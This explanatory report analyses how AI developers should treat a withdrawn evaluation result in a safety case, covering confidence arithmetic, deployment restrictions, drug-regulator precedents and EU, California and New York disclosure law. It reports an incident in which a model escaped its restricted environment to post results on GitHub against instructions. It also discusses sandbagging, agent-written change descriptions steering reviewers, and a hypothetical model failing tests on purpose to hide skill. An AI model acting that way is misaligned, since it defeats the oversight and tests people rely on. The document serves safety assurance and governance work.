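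The replacement claim is testable. RobotCorp's checks must catch at least a set proportion of the harmful changes that a specified adversary would attempt, without raising too many false alarms. The adversary is assumed to write code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and to be able to spread an attack over many separate changes. The new argument therefore relies less on a reviewer outsmarting the agent and more on automated checks that the agent cannot reach and on examining the agent's changes together.

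The withdrawal left RobotCorp with a better argument but no grounds yet to deploy the agent, because every item of evidence for the new claim is still marked "to be gathered" and the target proportion has no number. The team therefore changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should pay for the controls and tests, leaving deployment for later. The old claim that depended on the warrant remains in the document with nothing to justify that step, and the team expects to remove the whole branch.

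The team also reviewed ten defeaters about oversight. They considered four cancelled because each attacked the assumption that a human reviewer can beat the agent, which the new argument no longer relies on. They answered three about timing separately and cancelled one in part. They left one about sandbagging to another branch and the last to the robots' physical safety limits.

One of the cancellations, of the concern that the agent's own descriptions of its changes might sway reviewers, looks premature. Elsewhere in the same safety case, the team lists as a live defeater that the wording of such a description can steer a reviewer's attention. A developer that marks a concern as settled because the argument has changed should search the whole case for the same concern worded differently.

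### How much confidence remains

Model M's developer can quantify the loss of E1 with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the developer assigns ratios of 6 to E1, 4 to E2 and 2 to E3. It starts with even odds (1 to 1) that the claim is true and requires 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, before release. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the starting odds by each ratio in turn.

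| Evidence counted | Multiplication | Odds that the claim is true | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, E2 and E3 | 6 × 4 × 2 | 48 to 1 | 98.0% |
| E2 and E3 | 4 × 2 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% |
| E2 with the same faulty image, and E3 | 1.5 × 2 | 3 to 1 | 75.0% |

Without E1, the claim is still more likely true than false, but it falls below the required 95%, so the developer has to decide what uses of Model M to allow in the meantime. New evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 to bring the odds back to 19 to 1 (95%). If E2 is also affected, the new evidence would need a ratio of about 6.3, which is higher than E1's original ratio.

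Withdrawing E1 means setting its ratio to 1, as though nobody had run the test. This is reasonable even though 150 of the 200 tasks worked, because the fault made the test much less likely to catch a capable model. Under the developer's rule, a model passes if it solves at most 11 of the 200 tasks. If all the tasks worked, a model that can solve 10% of working tasks would pass about 1.7% of the time, assuming the tasks are equally hard and each attempt is independent. With 50 tasks broken, it would pass about 17% of the time.

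### When two results share a fault

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Otherwise, the developer must ask how surprising each result is given those already counted. Having different teams run the tests does not make the results independent if the teams used the same software, though people often assume it does.

E2 was 0 successes in 10 attempts. Suppose that a model without the ability would fail all ten 96% of the time, and a capable one only 24% of the time. The result is then four times as likely from a model without the ability, a ratio of 96 to 24. If the simulated network ran on the image that lacked a tool, a capable model would fail far more often. If its chance of failing all ten rose to 64%, the ratio would fall to 96 to 64, or 1.5. The score would be 0 out of 10 in either case, so it wouldn't show the change.

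Other engineers have met the same problem. In Gohar and colleagues' drone example, several sensors were supposed to back one another up, but combining them made the errors worse when the calibration was off. RobotCorp's case contains a similar doubt about automated code checkers, which people assume are diverse because they chose them to be. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues plan to measure whether the tools miss the same defects. Model M's developer could similarly compare the images, task sources, graders and prompts behind E1 and E2 before counting them as separate evidence.

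### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody measured the ratios 6, 4 and 2. To measure E1's ratio, the developer would need to run the suite on many models that it already knew to be capable or incapable of attacking a real network. Each ratio also has to account for any doubt about whether the tasks resemble a real attack. A critic can fairly say that the 98.0% is a guess and that reporting it to one decimal place makes it look more precise than it is.

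Attempts to put numbers on real safety arguments have not been very encouraging. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small piece of the cyber template with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole piece, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part. Multiplying the seven confidences gives this result, as does adding the seven doubts of 0.7%, which come to about 5%. They thought developers would find such confidence very hard to justify, and even harder for a full safety case. They also tried asking a panel of language models for the probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily correct. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic and expects many judgements to remain qualitative.

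The arithmetic is still useful when all the numbers people might reasonably defend lead to the same decision. Suppose the developer's staff can agree only that E2's ratio is between 2 and 6 and E3's is between 1 and 3. Starting from even odds, the two together give odds of between 2 to 1 and 18 to 1, or a probability of 67% to 94.7%. The claim falls short of 95% throughout that range, so the staff don't need to agree on exact values.

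The starting odds should get the same treatment. Even odds are rather generous if one presumes, as Buhl and colleagues do, that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise. With the original ratios, anyone who began below about 28% confidence would have rejected the claim even with E1, and anyone who began above about 70% would still accept it without E1. For everyone in between, withdrawing E1 changes the decision.

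### Resolving each doubt instead

The safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 method, argue that confidence can't be reduced to one measurement, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* reports. An analyst using their method should examine the positive argument in a safety case, then the defeaters against it, and finally the doubts that remain. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), somebody has to explicitly accept any unresolved defeater before the case is complete.

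For Model M, the developer would write down at least three doubts. The first is that E1's tasks were broken, an established fault that only repair, replacement or explicit acceptance can resolve. The second is that E2 may have used the same image, and the evaluator can check its records to find out. The third is that the experts behind E3 may have seen the 4% score, and the developer can ask them. The developer might settle the last two doubts within a day, and would learn more from doing so than from arguing about whether E2's ratio should be 3 or 4.

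*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that developers record this search as part of the safety case, much as engineers keep a log of hazards. It also suggests a countercase, an argument for the opposite of the top-level claim. Someone at the developer would argue as strongly as they can that Model M can attack a company network, using the remaining evidence and the successful transcripts from E1. This should reduce the temptation to look only for reasons the withdrawal doesn't matter.

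Some engineers have proposed turning the list back into a score by counting resolved defeaters, so a team that has resolved 9 of 10 reports "9|10". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* notes that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. A developer could list a dozen trivial defeaters, resolve them all and report a better fraction, while the loss of E1 still counted as only one.

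The most important doubts should therefore be investigated first. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest weighing how much a doubt could reduce confidence, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to prove right, and how much effort it would take to resolve. The shared image is a priority on nearly all of these criteria. Confidence drops from 88.9% to 75% if the image was in fact shared, and one message to the evaluator may settle whether it was.

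The two approaches agree about Model M, but they would disagree if the required confidence were 85%. E2 and E3 would then be enough to support the claim on the arithmetic alone, but Assurance 2.0 would still require the developer to deal with E1 or openly accept the loss. The stricter answer is better here, because developers shouldn't use ratios that nobody measured to treat a known fault as resolved. The numbers are more useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first.

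A developer can also test in advance whether its decision-makers understand how a withdrawal would affect the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues designed an exercise in which an expert declares one piece of evidence unreliable and the decision-maker must predict, in writing, which claims will weaken. They have not yet tried it on anyone. A manager who had predicted that losing E1 would make no difference should not have been the one to approve Model M's release.

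### How often conclusions change

Nobody seems to have counted how often a withdrawn test result changes the conclusion of an AI safety case. Medicine offers a partial parallel, because journals sometimes retract a trial after a meta-analysis has pooled it with others into one estimate. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) began with 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled their data. It reproduced 3,902 meta-analyses from those reviews, then reran each with the same methods but without the retracted trials.

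The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, and the result gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. Both happened in 3.9%, so roughly a fifth changed in at least one of these ways. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. Most conclusions held, but changes were far too common to assume that a conclusion still holds without checking it.

Smaller studies had disagreed about how much retracted data affects meta-analyses. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing the retracted data made no significant difference, and another of 22 in which it changed more than half. The BMJ study's figures deserve more weight because it is much larger and the researchers fixed their protocol beforehand.

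The study's findings do not transfer directly to AI safety cases. The trials in a meta-analysis estimate the same effect, whereas a safety case combines different kinds of evidence. The study also covered retractions for any reason, and a fabricated trial may distort an estimate differently than a missing software tool would.

The pattern of hidden reliance seems likely to carry over to AI safety cases. Half of the retracted trials had been in print for more than 21 months before retraction, which gave other researchers time to build on them. Xu and colleagues found 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted, and evidence from those reviews was used in 157 guideline documents. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

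Xu and colleagues also found that the odds of a change in direction were about 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with 10 studies as for those with 20 or more. Model M's safety case had three pieces of evidence, and the developer had given the largest ratio to the one it withdrew.

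## Deciding how the model may be used in the meantime

The developer required 95% confidence in its claim about Model M before release. Without E1, its confidence is 88.9%, or 75% if E2 shares the fault. Repairing or replacing the evidence may take weeks, and the developer has to decide what people may do with the model until then. Suppose Model M is already on sale and runs only on servers the developer controls.

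### The choices and what they depend on

The developer has five broad responses and can combine them.

| Response | What it means for Model M | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Customers notice no change | The remaining evidence still meets the preset standard, or the possible harm is small |
| Narrow the claim | Current uses go on, but nobody may cite the old claim to justify a new product or a new kind of customer | People understand the current uses well and would notice harm early |
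| Add safeguards | Filters block requests for help with attacks, and staff review suspicious accounts | There is evidence that the safeguards work |
| Restrict access | Only vetted customers can let the model run commands on other machines | The danger comes from a few features or from unknown users |
| Suspend | Nobody outside the developer can use the model | The harm would be severe and permanent, and a partial restriction would probably leak |

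Narrowing the claim is easier to abuse than the other responses, because a developer can reword its safety case without changing the product. A narrower claim reduces risk only if the permitted use also becomes narrower.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts restrictions by what the developer limits: who may use the model, how often, which features they get, and for what purpose. The last category is shutdown. The paper advises matching the restriction to the threat. A cap on requests slows a disinformation campaign, which depends on volume, but it would do little about Model M because one successful attack is enough to cause harm. Turning off the model's ability to run commands on other machines would do more.

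Restricting the model first and investigating afterwards has an advantage, because a developer can lift a restriction in an afternoon but nobody can undo a theft of medical records. Restrictions can also do lasting damage, though. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the applications customers have built on a model, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths. They want developers to arrange fallback systems beforehand and to include the right to restrict the model in their contracts. Acting early also helps. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its model Galactica after three days, before many other systems depended on either.

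A delay does less harm if the model is still in development, because no customers are using it yet. The hardest case is a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. O'Brien and colleagues consider the restrictions they discuss largely unenforceable for such a model. The developer could warn users and hold back the next version, but it could not recall the copies people already have. Because a developer can't correct a mistake in weights it has already published, it should demand more confidence before publishing them.

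### Working out the decision

Suppose that full use of Model M causes 100 units of expected harm a week if the claim is false and none if it is true. Restricting access removes that harm but causes a loss of 5 units a week, mainly because honest customers can no longer do some of their work. The developer calculates the expected harm from full use by multiplying 100 by the probability that the claim is false. The result is 2.0 units a week with E1, 11.1 without it, and 25 if E2 shares E1's fault. Restriction therefore becomes worthwhile when E1 is withdrawn, because the expected harm from full use then exceeds 5 units a week.

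The break-even point is a 5% chance that the claim is false, which matches the 95% confidence the developer required for release. The two should match, because otherwise the developer is treating the same risk differently depending on whether the product is already earning money.

The figure of 100 is invented, and the answer changes with it:

| Weekly harm if the claim is false | Expected harm with E1 | Expected harm without E1 | Expected harm with the shared fault | Decision if restriction costs 5 |
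|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | Continue in all three cases |
| 30 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 7.5 | Restrict only if E2 shares the fault |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 25 | Restrict once E1 goes |
| 1,000 | 20.4 | 111 | 250 | Restrict even with E1 |

Losing E1 alone changes the decision if the assumed harm is between 45 and 245 units, so staff whose estimates of the harm differ by a factor of five could still agree on what to do.

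The estimate has to include harm to people who never bought the product, such as the owners of a network that Model M attacks. If the developer counted only the tenth of the harm it expected to pay for, it would be using the first row and would continue whatever happened to E1.

Without E1, filters and monitoring would beat restriction only if they removed more than about 73% of the harm. They would add perhaps 2 units a week of their own, so the remaining harm would have to be below 3 units. The developer has no evidence that they would remove that much. Its safety case argued that the model lacked the ability, so no red team has tested the safeguards. It makes sense to restrict access now and loosen the restriction if testing shows that the filters remove enough of the harm.

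The length of the gap has made no difference so far because every loss is weekly. But moving customers to a restricted version may also cause a one-time loss, say 12 units. Restriction saves 6.1 units a week, so it would take about two weeks to recover that loss, and a developer that could repair E1 in three days would do better to continue without the restriction. A developer could therefore avoid a restriction by giving an optimistic repair estimate. To prevent this, it should commit to a date on which the restriction starts if E1 has not been repaired by then.

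### What developers have done when they could not rule out a danger

There are public examples of developers acting without adequate evidence, mostly because a new model had become too capable for the existing tests to show whether it posed a particular risk. None of these cases began with a withdrawn result, but they are still relevant because a developer that withdraws a reassuring result may also find that it can no longer rule out a risk.

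In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model and against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model needed these protections but could not rule it out. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests. Anthropic added filters that check requests and answers in real time, at first only for biological weapons, and offered exemptions to vetted organisations. It accepted that the filters would block some legitimate requests and use extra computing power. The company also said it might return to the previous protections if further evaluation showed they were enough.

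After its previous model, Anthropic had decided to prepare these protections before it knew whether the next one would require them. This preparation made the precaution much easier to take, because the company did not have to choose between an unprotected release and a long delay.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. Although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, it classified the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links levels of capability to safeguards. The safeguards included refusals and a system that sends suspicious requests to experts for review (Fortune, 2025). NTI's *Risky Business* praised the classification as an example for other developers. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the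 same classification, again without definitive evidence, and was still treating new models as High in biology in February 2026. A precaution can easily outlast the model that prompted it, so someone should be responsible for reviewing it.

The February 2026 case concerned hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three benchmarks that serve as warning signs: hacking competitions, attacks on web applications, and attacks on an emulated network. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary for High capability but not proof of it. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability and treated the model as High.

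The same reasoning would apply to a withdrawn result. OpenAI had placed the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If OpenAI had later withdrawn that finding, and the model had passed everything else, the company could not have ruled out High capability and should have added the High safeguards. The margin may have been thin, since GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90% on the web-application benchmark, which OpenAI associates with consistency. That is a difference of about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran.

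OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model, so the company did not have to withhold GPT-5.3-Codex from everyone. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of use. After a test result is withdrawn, a developer could likewise send high-risk traffic to an older model, if it still has one with sound safety evidence.

The response to Astra, an unreleased model, was broader. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*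 (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the preliminary evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the pause does not show what the company would have done about Astra alone. OpenAI reviewed the halted work item by item and gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems. It reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring models added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them.

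By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had restarted the large run on 28 August under new controls and planned to release the model with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a group of testers. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that its precaution was justified. If it had waited for proof before acting, it would have run a Critical model under weaker controls during that time.

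An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is closer to E1, because the tests had given false reassurance. The Indian Express reported that the company was using a new model internally, designed to work alone for very long periods, and that its tests had missed the model's tendency to get around restrictions. In one case, researchers told the model to post results only on Slack, but it escaped its restricted environment to post them on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the behaviour it had seen, retrained the model, and restored access under monitoring. Unlike Model M's developer, which has only lost a test result, OpenAI had seen its model misbehave.

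### The case for continuing

A restriction partly burdens people who use the model to prevent harm. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work. Suppose hospitals use Model M to find weaknesses in their own networks, and the burden of restricting it is therefore 15 units a week instead of 5. Continuing would then be the better choice after the loss of E1, at 11.1 units, but not if E2 shares the fault, which would raise that figure to 25.

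If Model M has been on sale for months and nobody has linked it to an attack, that is also evidence for the claim, but it is weak because attackers hide their methods and victims may not know which tools they used. If a clean record is 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it raises the odds that the claim is true from 8:1 to 12:1. The expected harm then falls to 7.7 units a week, which is still more than the 5 units lost by restricting the model.

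The more difficult argument is that suspending the model after every withdrawal could discourage staff from reporting faults. An engineer who notices the missing tool may decide not to mention it if the report would lead to a suspension. The rule could then leave more bad results in safety cases than it removes. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal harm among the reasons companies may hesitate to restrict a model, and add that cautious companies may fall behind less cautious competitors.

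But always allowing use to continue creates a worse incentive. A developer could run a careless test, use the result to get permission to release, and withdraw it later without consequence. The incentive argument better supports responses that are proportionate and known in advance. The developer can protect an engineer who reports a fault and treat concealing one as misconduct. It should not waive the restriction as a reward for reporting, because the risk to outsiders is the same however the fault was discovered.

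### How drug regulators treat discredited studies

Drug regulators have had to make this decision for hundreds of products. To sell a generic drug, a company must show that the drug is bioequivalent to the brand-name version, meaning the body absorbs the active ingredient at a similar rate and to a similar extent. Some companies pay contract laboratories to run the bioequivalence studies. If a laboratory turns out to be unreliable, many drugs lose their evidence at once, though the drugs may be fine.

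The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected two such laboratories in India, Synchron Research Services and Panexcell Clinical Lab, in November 2019. According to FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021), the inspections and its own data analyses found misconduct that had produced invalid results. On 16 September 2021 FDA rejected the laboratories' studies and told drug companies to repeat them elsewhere if an approval depended on them.

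The approvals stood, but FDA changed the affected drugs' equivalence rating to BX, which means the data are insufficient to decide whether they are equivalent. Generics with adequate studies are generally rated AB, for therapeutically equivalent. Doctors could still prescribe a BX drug, but FDA no longer recommended that pharmacists automatically substitute it for the brand-name version. FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Data Integrity Violations at Panexcell Clinical Lab* states that companies had 30 days to present a plan to repeat the studies or withdraw the product. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* reported that more than 100 applications, and potentially 200, were downgraded.

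FDA had searched reports from patients and doctors and found no sign that the drugs were unsafe. It advised patients not to change their treatment without consulting a health professional. When it acted against another laboratory, Raptim Research, FDA (2025) explained that it gives such advice because stopping a drug can be dangerous. It also checked that supplies of the affected drugs would meet demand.

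FDA refined the method in later cases. After FDA rejected data from Synapse Labs, its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) gave companies a year to submit adequate repeat studies and kept the BX rating in place until they did. With Raptim, FDA rejected the laboratory (in vitro) studies outright but judged studies in living subjects case by case. A company could justify its old data, re-analyse the samples or run a new study.

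The BX rating is a good model for narrowing a claim because it changes what people do, requiring someone to make a decision where substitution used to be automatic. In the 2021 case, the change was too slow, and the old ratings stayed in place for almost 22 months after the inspections.

European regulators took a stricter view of Synchron. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) confirmed its recommendation to suspend around 100 generics, although it had no evidence that any of them was harmful or ineffective (*Synchron Research Service*, 2022). It spared drugs with adequate data from other sources, including eight for which it found another study during re-examination. National authorities could postpone a suspension if patients had no good alternative. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* reports a similar recommendation from December 2023 on more than 400 medicines, of which around 35 had enough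 other evidence to avoid suspension. For critical medicines, the postponement could last up to two years, with new data due within one year.

Both regulators had found Synchron's data unreliable and neither had found evidence of harm, so they disagreed mainly about what should happen by default. EMA's approach is closer to the presumption in a safety case that a system is unsafe until somebody shows otherwise. FDA's approach is easier to defend for generic drugs than it would be for Model M, because a generic contains a familiar ingredient and doctors can watch the patients who take it. An attack by Model M would hurt people who never chose to use the model, and they might not discover the attack for months.

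Model M's developer could therefore adopt EMA's default and its exception for critical uses. It would let only vetted customers use the model to run commands on other machines, but a hospital that relies on the model for defence could keep that feature under supervision. Like both regulators, the developer would first look for other adequate evidence, in this case by asking the outside evaluator about the software image behind E2. It would also set a deadline for the new evidence. If the evidence had not arrived by then, the restriction would stay and the developer would have to consider suspending the model.

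## What the developer must disclose, to whom and when

Model M's developer has restricted access and set a date for new evidence. If it waited to announce the withdrawal and the replacement together, so that customers and regulators heard of the problem along with its solution, people would rely on the old claim for weeks. A hospital that chose Model M because of its safety case would believe there was a 2% chance that the model could attack a small network, while the developer privately put the chance at 11%, or 25% if E2 shared the fault.

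Waiting also makes disclosure of the old result depend on how the new test goes. The developer will happily publish a good replacement result with a note about E1, but has a reason to wait longer if the new test goes badly or runs late. An early notice avoids this and needs only facts the developer already has: which result it has withdrawn, which claims cited that result, and what it has done about access. The developer can fairly take a day or two to confirm that the fault is real.

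The law only partly supports early notice. Most reporting duties are meant for dangerous events, such as a stolen model or an attack, and a withdrawn test harms nobody by itself. The law covers withdrawn tests mainly through rules about keeping documents current and not misleading people.

Suppose that Model M's developer earns more than $500 million a year, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train the model, and sells it in the European Union, California and New York. Suppose also that the developer has signed the EU's code of practice and cited E1 in its public system card and in its assessment of catastrophic cyber risk. These laws mostly concern very large harms, so much of what follows would not apply if the developer had used E1 only to discuss attacks on small companies.

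### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that develop a model and put it on the market. It is strictest about general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models, which could harm health, safety or society on a large scale. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Model M is well above that threshold. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

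The European Commission's *Article 53* contains the duty that E1 most directly affects. A provider must keep its technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. A file that still lists E1 as 8 out of 200, with no mention of the fault, is out of date, so the developer must amend it even if the claim about Model M still holds. But the act sets no deadline for the amendment and does not require the developer to send the new version to anyone who has not asked for it.

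The same article requires the developer to give businesses that build products on the model enough current information to understand what the model can and cannot do. If the developer told a security-software company that Model M cannot attack a network unaided, it should now tell that company that the claim has lost supporting evidence. The duty is less clear if the information never mentioned hacking. A business that thinks it has received outdated information can complain to the European Commission, as the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains.

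Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can also ask the developer directly for the documentation or any further information it needs to check compliance, and it sets the deadline for the reply. The developer remains fully responsible for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, even if its lawyers sent it. If the Commission asks for Model M's test results a week after the withdrawal and someone in the legal department sends a file that predates it, the developer has supplied incorrect information, even if nobody meant to deceive.

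That mistake could lead to a fine under the European Commission's *Article 101*, which sets a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission must first give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

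Providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). Withdrawing E1 is not a serious incident.

### The Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the rule that comes closest to covering a withdrawn result. Companies may follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before selling a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report includes all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because 50 of E1's 200 tasks were broken, five random samples would have had about a 77% chance of including at least one broken task, so the AI Office may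 already hold a transcript that shows the fault.

Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification "has been materially undermined". One of the measure's examples covers developments that undermine the external validity of the evaluations (how well they predict what the model does outside the test), as well as any other reason to think that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. E1 fits the second part of that example, because a missing tool makes the result wrong even within the test.

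A withdrawn result alone is therefore not always enough to require disclosure. If the developer's confidence had fallen from 98% to 96%, it could reasonably have argued that its justification still stood, because its own standard was only 95%. Its actual confidence is 88.9%, and it would struggle to argue that the shortfall is immaterial.

A developer can settle this question in advance. Under Measure 7.2, the developer lists in the Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If that list had included "we withdraw E1 and do not replace it", the withdrawal would have met the first example in Measure 7.6 without any debate over what "materially" means.

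Once the test in Measure 7.6 is met, the developer must carry out a full new risk assessment, though it can reuse the parts that are still sound. Under Measure 4.2, it can keep selling the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary and add safeguards. For a signatory, restricting Model M is therefore prudent and also fulfils a commitment.

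The developer should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time", and Measure 7.7 then gives it five business days to share a confirmed update with the AI Office. An update is confirmed once it has the approvals that the developer's own procedures require. If the new assessment takes eight weeks and the approvals take two, the AI Office might not hear of the withdrawal until the eleventh week. The developer would still have met every deadline if ten weeks counts as reasonable.

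The code also requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models, but the developer can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. Withdrawing E1 changes the evidence about Model M but not the model itself, so the exception would apply and the developer would not have to disclose the withdrawal through a six-month update.

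Another part of Measure 7.7 offers a better precedent. To avoid delaying a launch, a developer may deliver a report or an update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the developer must send an interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding. After a withdrawal, a developer could voluntarily do the same, sending a short interim notice in the first week and the full update when the new assessment is ready.

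The updated report must include a changelog that explains what changed and why, with a version number and a date. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public may see much less, because Measure 10.2 requires the company to publish a summary, or an update to one, only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The developer may also need to update Model Reports for models other than Model M. The code relaxes some requirements for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model", which has usually passed the full assessment. If the developer used Model M as the reference for a later model, that model's eligibility for the relaxed requirements depends partly on E1.

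### When the search finds an incident

While looking for the fault, the developer may find something it must report quickly. Anthropic found four incidents by searching its old transcripts for models that had reached the open internet. If Model M's transcripts showed that the model had broken into a real company's network during E1, the developer would have a suspected cyberattack to report as well as the withdrawn result.

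The code sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

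A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines do not pause while the developer investigates what went wrong with the test, so the people checking the transcripts need to know whom to contact.

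### Who has signed the code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

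Companies that have not signed the code must still comply with the AI Act and show the Commission how they do so. Measure 7.6 does not apply to them, but they would struggle to ignore a failed test and still meet their duty to assess systemic risk. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

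### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amendment replaced the whole text, so summaries of the original act are unreliable.

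The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Both laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserve their heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

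**Incident reports.** California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis, 2025) within 15 days. New York requires them to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of having reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require a report within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

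Withdrawing E1's result because a tool was missing is not a critical safety incident, because such incidents mostly involve actual injury or catastrophic harm. But New York's definition also covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Suppose Model M had instead failed E1's tasks on purpose to hide its skill. E1 tested hacking and was not designed to elicit deception, so the developer might have to report this within 72 hours.

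**Transparency reports.** When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report. Neither state expressly requires the developer to correct the report later, whether it was accurate when issued or contained an honest mistake. If the developer releases a modified Model M next spring, the new report will have to describe the assessments as they stand at that time.

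**False statements.** Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* summarises the Californian version. The system card's count of 8 successes in 200 tasks was literally true, but it misled readers by implying that all 200 tasks worked. The developer believed they did, so the exception probably applies. A prosecutor might still ask whether it was reasonable to publish the figure without running a known solution through every task.

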